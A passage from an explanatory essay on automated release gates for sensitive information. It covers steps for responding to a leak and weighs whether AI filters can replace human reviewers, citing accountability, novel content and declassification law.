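The firm should write its response before the gate starts running, because the first hours after a leak matter most. A workable order is:

1. Stop the flow and save the filter, rules and logs exactly as they were.
2. Use the release record to find every consumer that received the item. Check agents' memories, caches and forwarded messages as well as mailboxes.
3. Assume that outsiders know the secret, and change whatever the firm can change. Tell anyone else whose secret it was, such as a supplier.
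4. Delete the copies.
5. Search earlier releases for items that could have passed through the same gap.
6. Work out whether the item bypassed the gate, broke the rule, followed a bad rule or carried hidden information. Repair that part and test it again.
7. Ask the responsible official to approve a restart.

In the third step, the firm shouldn't wait for proof that someone misused the information. The Australian changes recommend replacing a static credential, such as a stored password or key, as soon as anyone suspects a compromise. A leaked test result is worse because the firm can't replace it.

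Deletion can make a leak worse by drawing attention to it. If the firm tells its agent to erase the message about bench 1, anyone who can read the agent's instructions learns which message mattered. Deleting the whole day's messages reveals less. The Directorate recommends using trusted systems, separate from the compromised one, to plan the response to an intrusion, and the firm should likewise coordinate its response away from the office network.

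### Reasons to keep a person on every item

The first argument is accountability. A reviewer can explain why she approved an item, and her employer can discipline her if she was careless, which it can't do to a filter. Australian policy holds users accountable for the transfers they perform, and since September it has specified *human* users.

The organisation can instead hold the official who approved the rule accountable. Her responsibility is more remote because she may never see the item that leaks, but responsibility under full human review is also less personal than it seems. In the example, 1,000 hours of daily review would need 125 people, each reading 160 items in an eight-hour day. If they let through 4 forbidden items a day, as the expected error rate implies, punishing four reviewers won't change much, whereas the official can change the rule, the volume or the filter. Accountability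 is therefore a reason to name her and give her the power to stop the gate, but it doesn't require someone to read every item.

Novel content is a stronger reason for human review. A publication from Wharton's Mack Institute argues that people will always be necessary when generative AI classifies intelligence, and that models need extensive testing first. A Canisius University blog post contrasts language models with older inference systems, which used a limited set of rules that people had written and could check for dangerous conclusions. A language model can combine troop reports, sensor data and technical documents in ways that nobody has listed.

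For fixed forms the answer is simple, because the gate holds anything not on its list. The objection mostly stands for prose, because a filter may give a low score to a secret unlike any in its training examples, and a test on old secrets would not reveal this. People have a similar weakness, since a reviewer who knows only the valve project may not recognise a conclusion that combines it with the pump project. Some of her skill is also specific to one producer. Scientific American describes how military users of an AI model learn by trial and error which of its outputs need a second look, and much of that experience may lose its value when the model changes. Still, a reviewer can stop at something unfamiliar and ask a colleague. The firm should keep her checking bench advice until it has evidence that a filter can recognise new secrets too.

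The third argument is legal. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 lets only certain officials declassify information: the one who classified it, a successor or supervisor, or someone with written authority. A program therefore cannot declassify information, however accurate it is.

Much of what leaves a classified network was never classified. Releasing it requires confirming that it contains no secrets, not deciding to make a secret public. Even for real downgrading, an official could decide in advance that ship positions rounded to the nearest degree may go to a certain partner, and a guard would only apply that decision. Officials already write security classification guides that tell others what to protect. According to AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process*, a former Air Force security director urged the service in 2025 to digitise the manual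 process of producing these guides. Advance decisions would be easier to apply if software could read the guides.

This reply applies only to what the official can approve in advance, such as a format or a rounding rule, and not to the meaning of prose that the producer hasn't written yet. Where the law requires a person to approve each transfer, an agency would need that rule changed before it could automate release, even if the filter makes fewer errors. A private firm has more freedom with its own secrets but less with its suppliers', because a confidentiality agreement may forbid releasing information that the firm considers harmless.
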